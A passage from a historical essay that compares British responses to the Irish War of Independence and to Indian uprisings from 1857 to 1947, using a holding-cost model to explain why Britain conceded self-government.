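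Even at full strength, 18 battalions would have brought the garrison to only about 74,000. Colonel Sir Hugh Elles, a tank commander who visited that summer, doubted that reinforcements would help without rigorous martial law. He told the Cabinet that four divisions were "besieged in driblets" across a third of the country, and that six would be besieged across half of it. In September Wilson wrote that defeating the rebels would take 100,000 to 200,000 men and one or two years. He showed no calculation, and such a wide range was probably a guess. But the higher figure was nine-tenths of the volunteer army that Churchill had planned for everywhere outside India.

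### From a vote against a truce to an invitation

The army was already overstretched when the Cabinet rejected a truce on 12 May, so overstretch alone does not explain why ministers changed their minds. They had hoped that elections would produce moderates who would accept limited self-government while the army wore down the IRA. That hope ended on 24 May, when Sinn Féin swept the southern elections unopposed. Over the next few weeks Macready, Elles and Wilson told ministers how much more force they would need.

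Partition also made a settlement easier. Lloyd George depended on Conservatives who supported the Ulster unionists, and he had said he would not break up his coalition over Ireland. Once Northern Ireland had its own parliament, he could offer the south much more without placing unionists under a government in Dublin. The South African prime minister, Jan Smuts, who had fought the British as a guerrilla, pressed this argument in London. According to Dorney, Smuts and Lloyd George drafted the conciliatory speech with which King George V opened the northern parliament on 22 June. Two days later Lloyd George wrote to de Valera.

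The invitation to de Valera was partly a preparation for war. Worthington-Evans told Wilson on 27 June that the government had sent it "to get England on our side". Ministers might not need to fight if de Valera accepted, and could tell voters that they had tried to make peace if he refused. Lloyd George had refused the previous December to negotiate unless the IRA gave up its weapons, but the truce did not require this.

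### Reprisals and British opinion

From January to early June 1921 the army carried out official as well as unofficial reprisals, and Ainsworth counts 191 houses burned in them. History Hit's *Not Our Finest Hour* quotes a newspaper's view that accounts of arson by soldiers "must fill English readers with a sense of shame". By March 1921 Lloyd George's own constituency party was warning him that he might lose his seat.

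But the government had continued reprisals for months despite the protests. Opinion mattered more in June because the next step was far harsher. In *Ireland*, a Press Association report of 30 May, General Sir Frederick Maurice warned that sending reinforcements would lead to the reconquest of Ireland. Another officer thought methods as brutal as those the army had used in the Scottish Highlands after the 1745 rising might work, but that the public would never tolerate them.

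Wilson's view is the most telling because he was Britain's most aggressive general, and even he doubted that the country would see the war through. On 22 June he told Worthington-Evans that he was "wholly opposed" to more coercion unless England supported it. Worthington-Evans replied that England did not support it and could not be persuaded to. Wilson feared that the army would break if it tried coercion and failed. By early July a growing number of officers and men were asking not to serve in Ireland. The war was limited for Britain, as Mack would have expected.

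### The United States and the Washington conference

Lloyd George took American opinion into account, but it did not make him stop reprisals. In October 1920 he told Sir Henry Wilson, the head of the army, that he would take public responsibility for them, but only after the American presidential election, because he did not want to give the Democratic candidate an anti-English slogan. The army began official reprisals two months after the vote. Wilson saw the American relief fund as foreign interference brought on by the government's failure to govern. Churchill complained that Britain was getting "an odious reputation".

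That November the United States hosted a conference in Washington on naval disarmament and the Pacific. Britain wanted it to succeed, partly to avoid an expensive race to build battleships. In August the republican periodical *Old Ireland*, quoted by Hanley in *The Treaty*, argued that England could attend while still at war in Ireland "but she would rather not". The conference may help explain why Britain kept negotiating that autumn, but it cannot explain the invitation to de Valera, which came before President Harding publicly proposed the conference in July. Britain already wanted good relations with the United States, but the American government made no threat over Ireland like the one it later made to the Dutch over Indonesia. American influence was a form of outside leverage, and probably the weakest of the pressures on Britain.

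### An IRA short of ammunition

The rebels' position was also getting worse. British intelligence intercepted letters in which IRA commanders warned that some of their best units would soon have to stop fighting for lack of weapons and ammunition. On 25 May the Dublin IRA burned the Custom House, a centre of British administration, but five of its men were killed and more than 70 captured. Soldiers and police almost caught Collins several times in the following weeks. The previous December he had said that the IRA could not hold out if Britain gave its forces "a free hand for ruthlessness".

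Yet the IRA was still attacking. RTÉ reports 67 attacks on British forces in Dublin in April and 93 in June. British army losses in the first half of 1921 were double those of the previous six months. On 2 June an IRA column in County Mayo killed seven policemen without losing a man and captured enough weapons to multiply its firepower.

Some British officers believed they were about to win, which would mean the truce saved the IRA from defeat. Ministers had good reason to distrust this forecast, because the officers had already promised victory in six weeks, then by May, then by autumn. Macready himself had written in February that killing Collins and fifty of his best men would not make much difference. Major Bernard Montgomery, later a field marshal, thought the army could probably have crushed the rebellion, but that it would have "broken out again like an ulcer" once the troops left.

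The IRA's endurance therefore seems to have been essential to the result, even if it could not have lasted much longer. If the IRA had collapsed in the spring, ministers would not have needed to consider conquering Ireland by autumn. But how long it had to last depended on how overstretched the British army was and what the British public would accept. With another 50,000 men and a public willing to accept mass executions, Macready could have ignored his October deadline.

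### What the treaty gave and withheld

In July 1921 Lloyd George offered southern Ireland dominion status, including control of its own taxes and its own army, neither of which he had been willing to grant the previous December. Wilson called the terms "an abject surrender to murderers". De Valera rejected them because they fell short of full independence, but after much correspondence he sent Griffith, Collins and others to negotiate in London.

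The delegates signed the Anglo-Irish Treaty on 6 December 1921. The new Irish Free State would govern itself and Britain would withdraw its garrison, but members of the Free State's parliament had to swear an oath that included a promise to be faithful to the king. Britain kept naval bases in the south. Northern Ireland could stay out of the Free State, and a commission would settle the border. Erskine Childers, the delegation's secretary, had warned that Britain's earlier defence proposals would keep Ireland in "complete political, subjection to Britain", according to *Trinity Seminar on Disbandment of Irish Regiments* (2017). His warning proved too pessimistic, as Britain handed over the bases in 1938 and Ireland stayed neutral in the Second World War.

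The ports mattered because Britain had always valued Ireland partly for its position. Wilson had written in March that a hostile Ireland beside Britain's sea routes would be fatal to the Empire. Keeping bases at the ports therefore reduced what Britain stood to lose by leaving (V).

### Could Britain have gone back to war?

Lloyd George told the Irish delegates that the alternative to signing was war, but he would have struggled to fight one quickly. Wilson told a government committee in October that 69 battalions were in Ireland, at a third of their proper strength, and only four in Great Britain. In August he had proposed enlisting 40,000 extra infantrymen for a year. He had no reserve anywhere, so in November he was sending artillerymen to Ireland as mounted infantry.

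But Britain could hurt Ireland without reconquering it. Callwell reports that in August Lloyd George had suggested withdrawing the army and blockading the country if fighting resumed. A blockade would have needed far fewer soldiers, and the rebels had no navy to break it. Wilson disliked that idea and had his own plans to put all 26 counties under martial law and take over the railways and post.

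The offer of dominion status also made a new war easier for Britain to justify. Lloyd George said that if Ireland broke the treaty, "the civilised world will say England is blameless". Foreign opinion had encouraged Britain to offer terms, but it gave the Irish little help in holding out for better ones. Hanley notes that no major power was willing to support Irish resistance to what looked like a generous settlement, and that most Irish emigrants found it acceptable.

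### The Dáil debates the world situation

The Dáil debated the treaty until 7 January 1922, when it voted 64 to 57 to approve it. Many opponents thought Britain was bluffing. Harry Boland, who had spent much of the war in the United States, said Britain had too many imperial commitments to intervene again. Wilson's figures largely support his claim if intervention meant reconquest, but not if it meant a blockade.

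Boland also argued that the treaty would put Ireland on Britain's side against Ireland's own allies in India and Egypt. Griffith replied that he sympathised with the "poor Egyptians and the poor Indians", but that his own countrymen came first. Another supporter of the treaty, the IRA commander Eoin O'Duffy, promised that British soldiers and police would soon leave Ireland for good, although he knew they were staying in the north.

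The evacuation began on 20 January 1922, when 2,000 soldiers boarded ships in Dublin, according to Century Ireland's *Evacuation of British crown forces from Ireland begins*. About 4,000 of the troops leaving Ireland went directly to India and Egypt, so Boland had been right that peace in Ireland would help Britain hold its other possessions.

### Would Britain have paid for reconquest without an empire?

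About 142,000 British soldiers were outside the United Kingdom in November 1920. Sending them all to Ireland would have raised the garrison to about 192,000, near the top of Wilson's range. But a Britain without an empire would not have kept so many soldiers, and Indian taxpayers were paying for those in India. Britain would also still have needed troops for strikes at home.

Ireland would also have been worth less to Britain. In 1920 Wilson told Churchill that if Britain left Ireland it would lose its empire, and he thought Irish ports were vital because an enemy might use them. Neither reason would have applied if Britain had no empire or naval rivals. Britain could have reconquered Ireland more easily, but it would have gained less and would still have had to govern a population that had voted overwhelmingly for Sinn Féin. It would probably have offered self-government anyway, perhaps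 later and on worse terms. This depends heavily on British voters, because a government that could ignore them might have carried out Macready's executions and kept Ireland by force.

The Irish Civil War shows how much depended on who was ruling. In 1922 the part of the IRA that rejected the treaty fought the new Free State. It was far better armed than the IRA had been in 1921, but it lost its main positions within a few months and gave up the following year. The Free State used harsh emergency powers and had British equipment and the support of most voters. Its soldiers were Irish and had no other country to go home to. The two wars differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of Britain's empire or its rivals, but comparing them shows that the IRA's endurance against Britain did not come from military strength alone. Montgomery thought that only an Irish government could really stamp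 out the rebellion.

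## India, 1857–1945: uprisings that failed, with and without foreign sponsors

Indians revolted against British rule several times before Britain left in 1947. They had no foreign help in 1857, German help in the First World War and Japanese help in the Second. Between the wars, Mohandas Gandhi led two mass campaigns that did not rely on weapons or foreign governments. None of these efforts drove the British out at the time, so we can compare them with 1947, as the third test requires.

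### The Bengal Army mutinies, 1857

In 1857 the East India Company, a trading company, ruled India on Britain's behalf. It had separate armies in Bengal, Madras and Bombay, and most of the soldiers in each were Indian. The largest, the Bengal Army, had 24,000 Europeans and 135,000 Indians, according to the National Army Museum. After annexing the Punjab in 1849, the Company had reduced the number of British regiments to save money and to free men for the Crimean War.

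Indian soldiers at Meerut mutinied on 10 May 1857. They went to Delhi, 40 miles away, and asked the elderly Mughal emperor, Bahadur Shah Zafar, to lead them. He had almost no power, and he agreed reluctantly. The mutiny spread across northern and central India, where many civilians and several dispossessed rulers joined it.

Saul David's *The Bengal Army and the outbreak of the Indian Mutiny* (2001) calculates that 40,412 regular Indian soldiers of the Bengal Army had mutinied by the end of 1857. The British had disarmed or disbanded another 26,681 because they did not trust them, and only 6,065 regulars had stayed loyal. David thinks about 50,000 trained soldiers fought the British, since many mutineers went home and some of the disarmed men joined the revolt.

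Historians disagree about why the soldiers mutinied. The best-known explanation is that the army issued cartridges greased with cow and pig fat, which offended Hindus and Muslims. R. C. Majumdar, writing in 1957, thought religious grievances were the main cause. S. N. Sen, who wrote the Indian government's centenary history, thought the revolt began as a fight for religion and ended as a war of independence. David argues that most of the soldiers' grievances were professional: low pay, slow promotion and distant officers. He argues that the soldiers hoped restored Indian rulers would be better employers.

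The rebel soldiers' new employers could not pay them. The emperor's recruiters promised infantrymen 30 rupees a month, compared with the seven the Company had paid, but he had no treasury and could not collect taxes during the fighting. By early September his army was demanding 573,000 rupees a month and threatening to plunder Delhi. On 2 September each infantryman received one rupee. David's evidence about the soldiers' motives is less reliable, because some of it comes from men who testified to the British after the defeat and had good reason to call the soldiers greedy. But the shortage of money was real, and a foreign patron could have eased it.

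### How Britain reconquered the north

No foreign state intervened on the side of the rebels of 1857. Nepal sent troops, but they fought for the British. Britain also had no peer rival to fight, because it had finished the Crimean War in 1856 and a short war with Persia in the spring of 1857.

Britain could therefore draw on troops from across its empire. The Governor-General sent orders to Ceylon to divert soldiers bound for China, according to an account in the NZETC digital library. The University of Sussex's *Mobilising an Empire* (2016) describes how Britain moved soldiers in disguise across a foreign country where it had no jurisdiction. David puts the number of European troops in India at 43,000 before the mutiny and 98,000 by the time Britain had completely suppressed it in 1859.

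Most of these reinforcements arrived too late for the capture of Delhi, which the National Army Museum considers the decisive event in the war. Its *Decisive events of the Indian Rebellion* reports that 4,000 men on the British side occupied a ridge outside the city in June and held it against more than 30,000 mutineers. By September they had 9,000 men and a siege train from the Punjab. Only a third of the men were British, and the rest were Sikhs, Punjabi Muslims and Gurkhas. They stormed the city on 14 September and took it after a week of street fighting.

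Indian soldiers also made up half of the 1,600 troops who defended the British headquarters at Lucknow. The revolt was almost entirely confined to the Bengal regiments, according to FIBIS's *Indian Mutiny*, so the British could still use the Madras and Bombay armies. A force from Bombay defeated the rebels in central India in the first half of 1858. The British executed thousands of people, many without trial, and killed many civilians who had taken no part.

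Robinson's theory suggests that a ruler is in serious trouble when its local recruits desert. By David's count, Britain lost the use of more than nine in ten of its regular Bengal soldiers, but it still won because it found other recruits, including Sikhs from the Punjab. The British had conquered the Punjab eight years earlier with an army that included Bengal soldiers, and many Sikhs did not want to help those soldiers restore a Mughal emperor. Leclerc had no comparable source of recruits when his officers defected in Saint-Domingue.

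In the holding-cost inequality, the mutiny sharply raised F, the number of British troops needed. But r stayed fairly low because Britain had no other major war, and c stayed low because Britain charged most of the cost to Indian taxpayers. India was also far too valuable to give up lightly. The mutiny is good evidence that Britain could reconquer a large part of India when it was at peace elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about 1947 because the rebels of 1857 had no national organisation and many of their leaders wanted to restore their own lost states.

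### An army designed not to mutiny

The British Crown took over the government of India in 1858, and a royal commission considered how to prevent another mutiny. According to David, its report recommended keeping about 80,000 European soldiers in India, with no more than two Indian soldiers for each European in Bengal and three in Madras and Bombay. It also recommended that the artillery be mostly European and that each regiment mix men of different castes and nationalities.

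The army also stopped relying on high-caste Hindus from the Ganges valley and recruited more Sikhs, Punjabi Muslims, Gurkhas and Pathans. According to the National Army Museum, the British believed that a more diverse army was less likely to unite against them. They gave Indian soldiers worse rifles than British soldiers had. They also offered Indian officers better prospects, though an ordinary infantryman's basic pay did not rise until 1895.

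David writes that the Indian Army then showed no serious disaffection until the Second World War. This is slightly too strong, because an Indian regiment mutinied in Singapore in 1915. But no mutiny after 1857 came close to the scale of that year's.

### Germany and the Ghadar plots, 1914–17

Indian migrants on the Pacific coast of the United States, mostly Punjabi Sikhs, founded the Ghadar party in 1913. *Ghadar* means "revolt", and the party hoped to start one in the Indian Army. The First World War seemed an excellent opportunity because Britain sent so many troops overseas that for a time only about 15,000 British soldiers were left in India. Thousands of Punjabi emigrants sailed home, some of them to fight.

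The conspirators planned for regiments in the Punjab to mutiny on 21 February 1915. When they suspected a leak, they moved the date to 19 February, but a police informer reported the new date too. The authorities disarmed suspect units and arrested many of the leaders before the mutiny could begin. Special tribunals later sentenced dozens of men to death.

The Singapore mutiny broke out on 15 February. Ghadar propaganda had reached the regiment, but its soldiers also had quarrels with their officers and feared that the army would send them to fight fellow Muslims in Turkey. The British put the mutiny down within days, with help from the crews of French, Russian and Japanese warships, and shot 47 mutineers.

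Germany gave Indian revolutionaries money and tried to send them weapons. Its agents bought several thousand rifles in the United States and loaded them on a schooner, the *Annie Larsen*, which was to meet a tanker off the Mexican coast. The two ships missed each other, and American officials seized the rifles in June 1915. Revolutionaries in Bengal waited for guns that never came, and the police tracked down and killed their leader, Jatin Mukherjee, that September. A German mission to Afghanistan could not persuade its ruler to invade India. After the United States entered the war in 1917, it tried conspirators who had worked in America at a trial in San Francisco.

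Germany was a patron by the first test because it delivered money, but not a very useful one. It could not get weapons past the British navy and the neutral American government, just as it failed to get them to Ireland. The rifles would have come too late for the Punjab rising anyway. That rising failed because the British had an informer and few soldiers or villagers were ready to join. Britain had very few troops of its own in India at the time, but it did not need many while its Indian soldiers and police obeyed.

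### Gandhi's theory of non-cooperation

Gandhi thought the British were vulnerable for the same reason. In 1909 he wrote in *Hind Swaraj* that the English had not taken India, but that Indians had given it to them. Roughly a thousand senior civil servants governed some 250 million people in British India, relying on Indian clerks to keep records, Indian police to make arrests and Indian villagers to pay taxes. Gandhi's argument was close to the theory Robinson published half a century later, and Gandhi based a plan on it.

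The Indian National Congress, the main nationalist organisation, adopted the plan in 1920. It was to work in stages:

1. Indians would return British titles, boycott elections and foreign cloth, and leave government schools and courts.
2. Officials would resign, followed by police and soldiers.
3. Taxpayers would refuse to pay.

The first stage would require relatively little sacrifice from participants and show how many people supported the movement. If it went well, the later stages would leave the government without staff or money. In the inequality, boycotts would reduce V, the value of India to Britain, and resignations would raise F.

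Gandhi rejected violence on principle, but also because it would have given the government an excuse to use its army and made Indian policemen fear for their lives. His method, which he called *satyagraha*, involved breaking laws openly and accepting the punishment. Robert Johnson (2014) writes in *Transitions* that it was based on the belief that the protesters' self-sacrifice would shame the British into stopping.

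### Non-cooperation, 1920–22

Gandhi promised self-government within a year. He allied with Muslims angry at Britain's treatment of the defeated Ottoman sultan, whom many of them regarded as the leader of Islam. Students left government schools, and imports of foreign cloth fell by more than two-fifths in a year, though a trade slump contributed. But very few officials resigned, and hardly any soldiers did. By early 1922 the government had jailed about 30,000 people and was still functioning.

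In February 1922, Gandhi was about to launch a tax strike in one district when a crowd led by Congress volunteers burned a police station at Chauri Chaura in northern India and killed 22 policemen. He called off the whole campaign. The police arrested him the following month, and he spent almost two years in prison.

The journalist and historian John Grigg (1994), in *Indo-British Mythology about the Approach to Independence*, compares this decision with the Anglo-Irish Treaty, signed two months earlier. Three million people in southern Ireland had won dominion status after a campaign that killed many policemen, while 300 million Indians still lacked it. Grigg thinks Gandhi probably delayed independence by a quarter of a century, though he accepts that an Indian Michael Collins might not have won it in the 1920s.

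A violent campaign would probably have done no better. The IRA fought an army that had to come from Britain, after much of the Irish police force had collapsed. Indian rebels would have faced Indian police and soldiers who were still obeying orders. Muslim tenant farmers in Malabar, on the south-west coast, took up arms in August 1921. By the official count, the army killed more than 2,300 of them, and it largely crushed the revolt within six months. The revolt was local and partly sectarian, with attacks on Hindus, so the comparison is imperfect, but Grigg does not explain how a larger one would have overcome the Indian Army.

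The campaign's main achievement was to turn Congress from a party of lawyers and other professionals into a mass movement. Britain gave up no powers in return for the end of the campaign.

### Civil disobedience, 1930–34

Gandhi began his second campaign by defying the salt laws. The government taxed salt and controlled its production, so the tax affected almost everyone, and anyone near the sea could break the law by collecting their own. In March 1930 Gandhi set out to walk about 240 miles to the coast, where he picked up some salt. Thousands of people copied him. The government would look weak if it ignored them, but arresting them would fill its prisons. By the end of the year it had jailed about 60,000 people.

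In April 1930 two platoons of the Royal Garhwal Rifles refused to act against crowds in Peshawar, near the Afghan border, and the British lost control of the city for several days. Such refusals could have made the theory work, but other units did not follow. The army's loyalty kept the British in power, but Gandhi later told a French journalist that he could not ask soldiers to disobey orders, because an independent India would need them to obey.

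In early 1931 Gandhi held eight meetings with the viceroy, Lord Irwin, totalling almost 24 hours. Irwin agreed to release most prisoners and to let people on the coast make salt for their own use, and Gandhi suspended the campaign and went to a constitutional conference in London. Grigg thinks Gandhi gained little from the talks except the prestige of negotiating as an equal. Irwin had already named dominion status as India's eventual goal in 1929, before the salt march, without setting a date. The London conference also achieved little. Gandhi resumed the campaign in 1932, but the government arrested him and outlawed Congress, and he ended the campaign in 1934.

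The reforms of 1919 gave the vote to only 5.5 million people in India. In 1935 Parliament passed a new constitution that extended it to about a quarter of adults and, by Grigg's account, gave the provinces almost complete control of their own affairs. But Britain kept essential powers at the centre. Grigg attributes this slow progress to weak pressure from Gandhi's movement, which posed no physical threat.

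The campaigns probably had some influence on the act, but Britain had promised gradual self-government in 1917, before either campaign began. The campaigns did more to prepare Congress to use the act. In the 1937 elections, Congress won 711 of the 1,161 seats it contested and a clear majority in five provinces. Its ministers then gave orders to police forces that had recently been arresting their supporters.

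### Japan, Roosevelt and the Cripps offer, 1942

In September 1939 the viceroy, Lord Linlithgow, consulted no Indian leaders before announcing that India was at war with Germany. The Congress provincial governments resigned in protest. By the time Japan entered the war in December 1941, Britain had made only vague promises of self-government. Japanese forces took Singapore in February 1942 and Rangoon, the capital of neighbouring Burma, in March.

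Japan's advance gave Congress leverage. David Whittington argues in *An Imperialist at Bay* (2015) that the threat of occupation encouraged Congress to demand more. He adds that American politicians, who disliked British colonialism and feared defeat in India, began to interfere. In March President Franklin Roosevelt suggested to Winston Churchill that India should have a temporary national government, modelled on the one the American states had formed during their revolution. Roosevelt's representative in Delhi, Louis Johnson, tried to broker a settlement. Whittington notes that American pressure usually came through such emissaries and rarely from the White House. Leo Amery, the British minister for India, still had to consider American opinion before he acted against Congress.

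Churchill's government sent Sir Stafford Cripps, a left-wing member of the War Cabinet who knew several Congress leaders, to Delhi in March. He offered India dominion status after the war, with provinces free to stay out of the new state. Until then, Indian leaders could join the viceroy's council, but Britain would keep control of defence. Grigg thinks Jawaharlal Nehru and some other Congress leaders were inclined to accept, and that Gandhi persuaded the party to refuse. Gandhi had supported Britain in the First World War in the hope of self-government and did not trust another promise to grant it later. Muhammad Ali Jinnah's Muslim League also rejected the offer, because it did not clearly promise a separate Muslim state.

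Roosevelt asked Churchill to let Cripps try again. Churchill refused, and Roosevelt did not press him further. The United States gave Congress outside leverage but was not its patron. It wanted a settlement because it wanted India in the war, and it was supplying Britain with weapons. Even so, a few months of Japanese victories and American advice had produced a much clearer promise of self-government than either of Gandhi's campaigns had.

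### Quit India, August to September 1942

Gandhi concluded that Britain was losing the war and would have to give way. On 8 August 1942 Congress called on the British to leave India at once and authorised a mass non-violent campaign, which became known as Quit India. Gandhi told his followers to "do or die".

The campaign was supposed to bring down the government by withdrawing cooperation on a scale Indians had never attempted. But British intelligence had intercepted Congress letters and infiltrated the party. Robert Johnson describes how the police arrested the leaders before the campaign had properly begun. The government outlawed Congress committees, seized their papers and stopped newspapers from reporting the campaign. It eventually held about 66,000 people.

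The arrests set off two weeks of riots. Crowds attacked post offices, courts and police stations, cut telephone lines and tore up railway track. The British were in most danger in Bihar and what is now eastern Uttar Pradesh, where the railways supplied the front against Japan. Linlithgow allowed the air force to fly low over crowds on the railway lines and fire flares and warning shots. Congress accused the pilots of machine-gunning people. Linlithgow told Churchill that he faced "by far the most serious rebellion since that of 1857" and that he had concealed how serious it was.

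The army used about 57 battalions and broke the revolt in most places within weeks, though small underground groups kept going in a few districts. The government counted just over 1,000 deaths, while Congress estimated between 4,000 and 10,000. Early in 1943 Gandhi fasted for three weeks in detention and survived, but Linlithgow refused to release him.

Neither peaceful nor violent resistance could defeat the government while the army was loyal. According to Robert Johnson, British intelligence intercepted an assessment in which Congress leaders concluded that a violent campaign had no chance for this reason. The peaceful part of the plan also needed soldiers, policemen and officials to stop working, and very few did. While Congress leaders were in prison, the Muslim League was free to build its support.

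### The Indian National Army

The Japanese captured about 45,000 Indian soldiers when Singapore fell and encouraged them to change sides. Thousands joined what became the Indian National Army (INA), but its first commander, Mohan Singh, quarrelled with the Japanese over the army's independence, and they arrested him at the end of 1942. Subhas Chandra Bose, a former president of Congress, rebuilt the army the following year. He had escaped British surveillance in 1941 and gone to Germany, which later sent him towards Asia by submarine. In October 1943 he proclaimed a provisional government of free India, which Japan and Germany recognised.

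At its largest, the INA had about 43,000 men and women, according to Robert Johnson's chapter. Many were former prisoners, and others were Indian civilians from Malaya and Burma. Prisoners joined for reasons including nationalism, anger at the British for losing Singapore, and fear of conditions in Japanese camps.

The INA had a full foreign patron in Japan, which supplied its weapons and bases and recognised its government. But the Japanese commanders doubted its fighting value and gave it little heavy equipment. About 6,000 of its soldiers took part in Japan's invasion of north-eastern India in March 1944. Bose expected Indians to rise and Indian soldiers to change sides when his troops crossed the border. Few did either. The British and Indian armies defeated the Japanese at Imphal and Kohima, and far more INA soldiers died of hunger and disease than in battle. The INA fought again in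 Burma in 1945, where many of its men deserted or surrendered, and it had collapsed by the time British forces reached Rangoon in May.

About 2.5 million Indians served on the British side in the Second World War, nearly sixty for every member of the Indian National Army (INA) at its peak. Robert Johnson reports that many regular soldiers had a low opinion of the INA's fighting ability and wanted the British to punish its members as traitors. A patron that armed Indian rebels still could not make the Indian Army join them. The INA became much more important politically after the war, when the British tried some of its officers.

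### Why the war made repression easier in 1942

The Second World War should have weakened Britain's hold on India, because Britain was fighting Germany, Italy and Japan at once and every soldier seemed more valuable elsewhere. Wilson had been unable to find enough troops for Ireland in 1921, when Britain was not at war with a major power.

In 1942, by contrast, the army was already in India. Britain had mobilised millions of soldiers to fight its rivals and had sent many of them to India to stop the Japanese. They could put down a revolt there without leaving the theatre of war. The timing also helped Britain. According to Robert Johnson, the authorities thought they had about six weeks before a Japanese offensive, for which they might need a reserve of 35,000 troops. Until then, Britain gave up relatively little by using those soldiers against rioters (r was low), but it had a strong reason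 to finish quickly. If Japan had attacked in August, the government would have had to choose between sending troops to the front and using them to protect the railways behind it.

As a rival power, Japan also raised V, the value of India to Britain. India provided soldiers and supplies and was the base for any attempt to retake Burma, so losing it might have meant losing the war in Asia. Rivalry with the West later raised the value of Czechoslovakia to the Soviet Union in the same way.

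The rebels also did not benefit from the unequal stakes that Mack describes, because Britain was not fighting a limited war. British voters had already accepted conscription and heavy taxes, and the House of Commons supported firm measures when it discussed attacking saboteurs from the air. Censorship kept much of the news from the public. In 1921, by contrast, the Cabinet had doubted that voters would accept the reconquest of Ireland.

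All this still depended on the Indian Army, which had grown to several times its 1939 size entirely through volunteers. The police stayed loyal too. Grigg argues that these men were loyal to India, not to Britain, because they wanted to keep the Japanese out. That was probably true of some, but the army also offered regular pay, and many of its soldiers came from the Punjab, where Congress was weak. The Muslim League opposed Quit India and, as Whittington points out, never withdrew its support for the war. The war alone would not have guaranteed this obedience, but it gave soldiers with different politics a common enemy.

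In December 1942 British commanders at army headquarters in India warned London that internal security was bound to get worse as the war ended, because the political parties were already preparing to fight for power.

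## India, 1945–1947: why Britain left after winning the war

Britain suppressed the Quit India movement within weeks in 1942, when it was losing to Japan. Japan surrendered three years later, and by August 1947 Britain had given up India, although Congress had launched no new mass campaign.

The Labour Party won the British general election of July 1945, and Clement Attlee became prime minister. Labour was committed to Indian self-government, but Churchill's wartime coalition had promised it too. Sir Stafford Cripps, now a minister under Attlee, later reminded Parliament that the coalition had repeatedly said his 1942 offer of dominion status remained open. Attlee did not intend to hand over power until the Indian parties agreed on who should receive it. India's elections that winter made agreement look unlikely. Muslims voted overwhelmingly for Muhammad Ali Jinnah's Muslim League, which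 wanted a separate state called Pakistan, while Congress dominated the other seats.

By the time the crises of 1946 began, Britain had therefore accepted that it would leave. Those crises can help explain why it left so soon and without the agreement it wanted, but not why it had promised to go.

### The trials and the naval mutiny

In November 1945 the army tried three officers of the Indian National Army (INA), which Japan had armed, at the Red Fort in Delhi for waging war against the king. They were a Hindu, a Muslim and a Sikh, so the trial gave all three communities a common cause. Jawaharlal Nehru joined the defence team. According to Robert Johnson, Congress argued that the INA had fought for India's freedom, and Indian civilians feared a British reign of terror. One British general had suggested deporting the men to Japan or using "the wall and the firing squad".

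The court sentenced the three officers to transportation for life, but the commander-in-chief, Sir Claude Auchinleck, cancelled the sentences in January 1946. He told his senior officers that enforcing them would have caused chaos in the country and probably mutiny in the army. The INA had achieved little in battle with Japan's support, but it greatly helped the nationalist cause after Japan's defeat.

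Sailors of the Royal Indian Navy mutinied in Bombay on 18 February 1946 over bad food, low pay and insults from their officers. The mutiny spread to Karachi and other ports, and as many as 20,000 sailors took part. Workers in Bombay went on strike in support, and more than 200 people died when troops and police put down the riots that followed. Congress leaders did not want to inherit a navy that disobeyed orders, and Vallabhbhai Patel persuaded the sailors to surrender after five days. British airmen at bases in India had also gone on strike in January because they wanted to go home.

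The National Archives' *Indian independence, part one* lists the mutiny, Quit India and the cost of the war as the reasons Britain realised it could no longer rule, and says that Attlee therefore sent ministers to India to negotiate. The order of events does not fit this account well, because the Cabinet had decided in January to send them, before the mutiny, although Attlee announced the decision the day after the mutiny began. The mutiny may have made ministers more anxious for the negotiations to succeed.

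### The Cabinet Mission and the Calcutta killings

The three ministers, including Cripps, arrived on 24 March 1946. According to Banglapedia's *Cabinet Mission*, they proposed a federation whose central government would control only defence, foreign affairs and communications. Provinces could form regional groups, which would have given the Muslim-majority areas much independence within one country. Grigg calls this partition under the guise of unity. Jinnah accepted the plan, probably for tactical reasons, but withdrew his acceptance when Nehru was evasive about whether Congress would abide by it. At the end of July the League announced that it would pursue Pakistan by "direct action".

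Jinnah named 16 August 1946 as Direct Action Day, and Hindus and Muslims in Calcutta began killing one another that morning. A military report written eight days later, which The National Archives reproduces, estimated at least 2,000 to 3,000 dead. Johnson gives about 4,000. Apart from a few senior officers, the police were unwilling to shoot. By early afternoon they had fired two rounds of buckshot, and two officers had emptied their pistols. The report did not blame them, on the grounds that they would have been accused of unnecessary firing if they had stopped the riot. Six British battalions took nearly a week to restore order, according to the National Army Museum's *Independence and Partition, 1947*.

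The Hindu and Muslim rioters were fighting over who would rule after the British left, not revolting against Britain. They left Europeans alone, and both sides advised the soldiers on how to beat the other. But the fighting still raised F, the number of troops Britain needed to hold India. The army had used about 57 battalions to suppress Quit India across the country, and it now needed six for a single city.

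### Too few officials and soldiers

Britain had fewer people to govern India with after the war than before it. In a speech recorded in Hansard, Cripps said that Britain had stopped recruiting Europeans into the senior Indian services during the war, and that by its end about half the officers were Indian. Many of the others had finished their terms and stayed only because emergency regulations required them to. The Indian Civil Service, the most senior of these services, had about a thousand officers. At Cripps's ratio, perhaps 500 of them were British, in a country of 400 million people.

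The government launched a new recruitment scheme in June 1945 but abandoned it a year later. Indian politicians objected to it, and ministers thought they could hardly recruit more Britons while promising to leave.

The British and Indian armies were also shrinking. MPs of all parties were pressing the government to bring British soldiers home, and by the spring of 1947 British forces in India were "little more than token", in the words of Lord Ismay, the viceroy's chief of staff. About 2.5 million Indians had served in the war, but by late 1946 the Indian Army was down to 800,000, and the government planned to cut it to 340,000 by mid-1947. Auchinleck thought it was already too small to keep order.

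### Wavell's plan, September 1946

The viceroy, Lord Wavell, was a field marshal who had commanded armies in the Middle East and India. On 7 September 1946 he completed a secret plan, called "Breakdown", for Britain to leave India in phases by the end of March 1948 if the parties could not agree.

Wavell reasoned that Britain was losing control of India whether or not it wanted to stay. The police and lower officials knew that British rule would soon end, so they were looking to their future employers, and many now put their own religious community first. A British governor had nobody to replace Indian ministers who threatened to resign, so he could no longer overrule them and had to rely on "persuasion and bluff". Wavell thought Britain could enforce its will for another eighteen months at most.

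He was less worried about the army. It was still much more reliable than the police, but he did not expect that to last while both main parties preached communal war and everyone knew its British officers would soon leave.

Wavell considered one alternative, in which Britain would send reinforcements and announce that it would rule for another fifteen or twenty years. Johnson has the impression that Wavell and his advisers would have preferred this, but Wavell assumed that London would not agree. He thought that Britain had to "either rule firmly or not at all".

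Attlee rejected the withdrawal plan. According to Grigg, he said world opinion would see it as "a policy of scuttle unworthy of a great power". In September 1946, therefore, foreign opinion gave Attlee a reason to stay longer, which counts against the view that it pushed Britain out.

### The Cabinet gives up on firm rule

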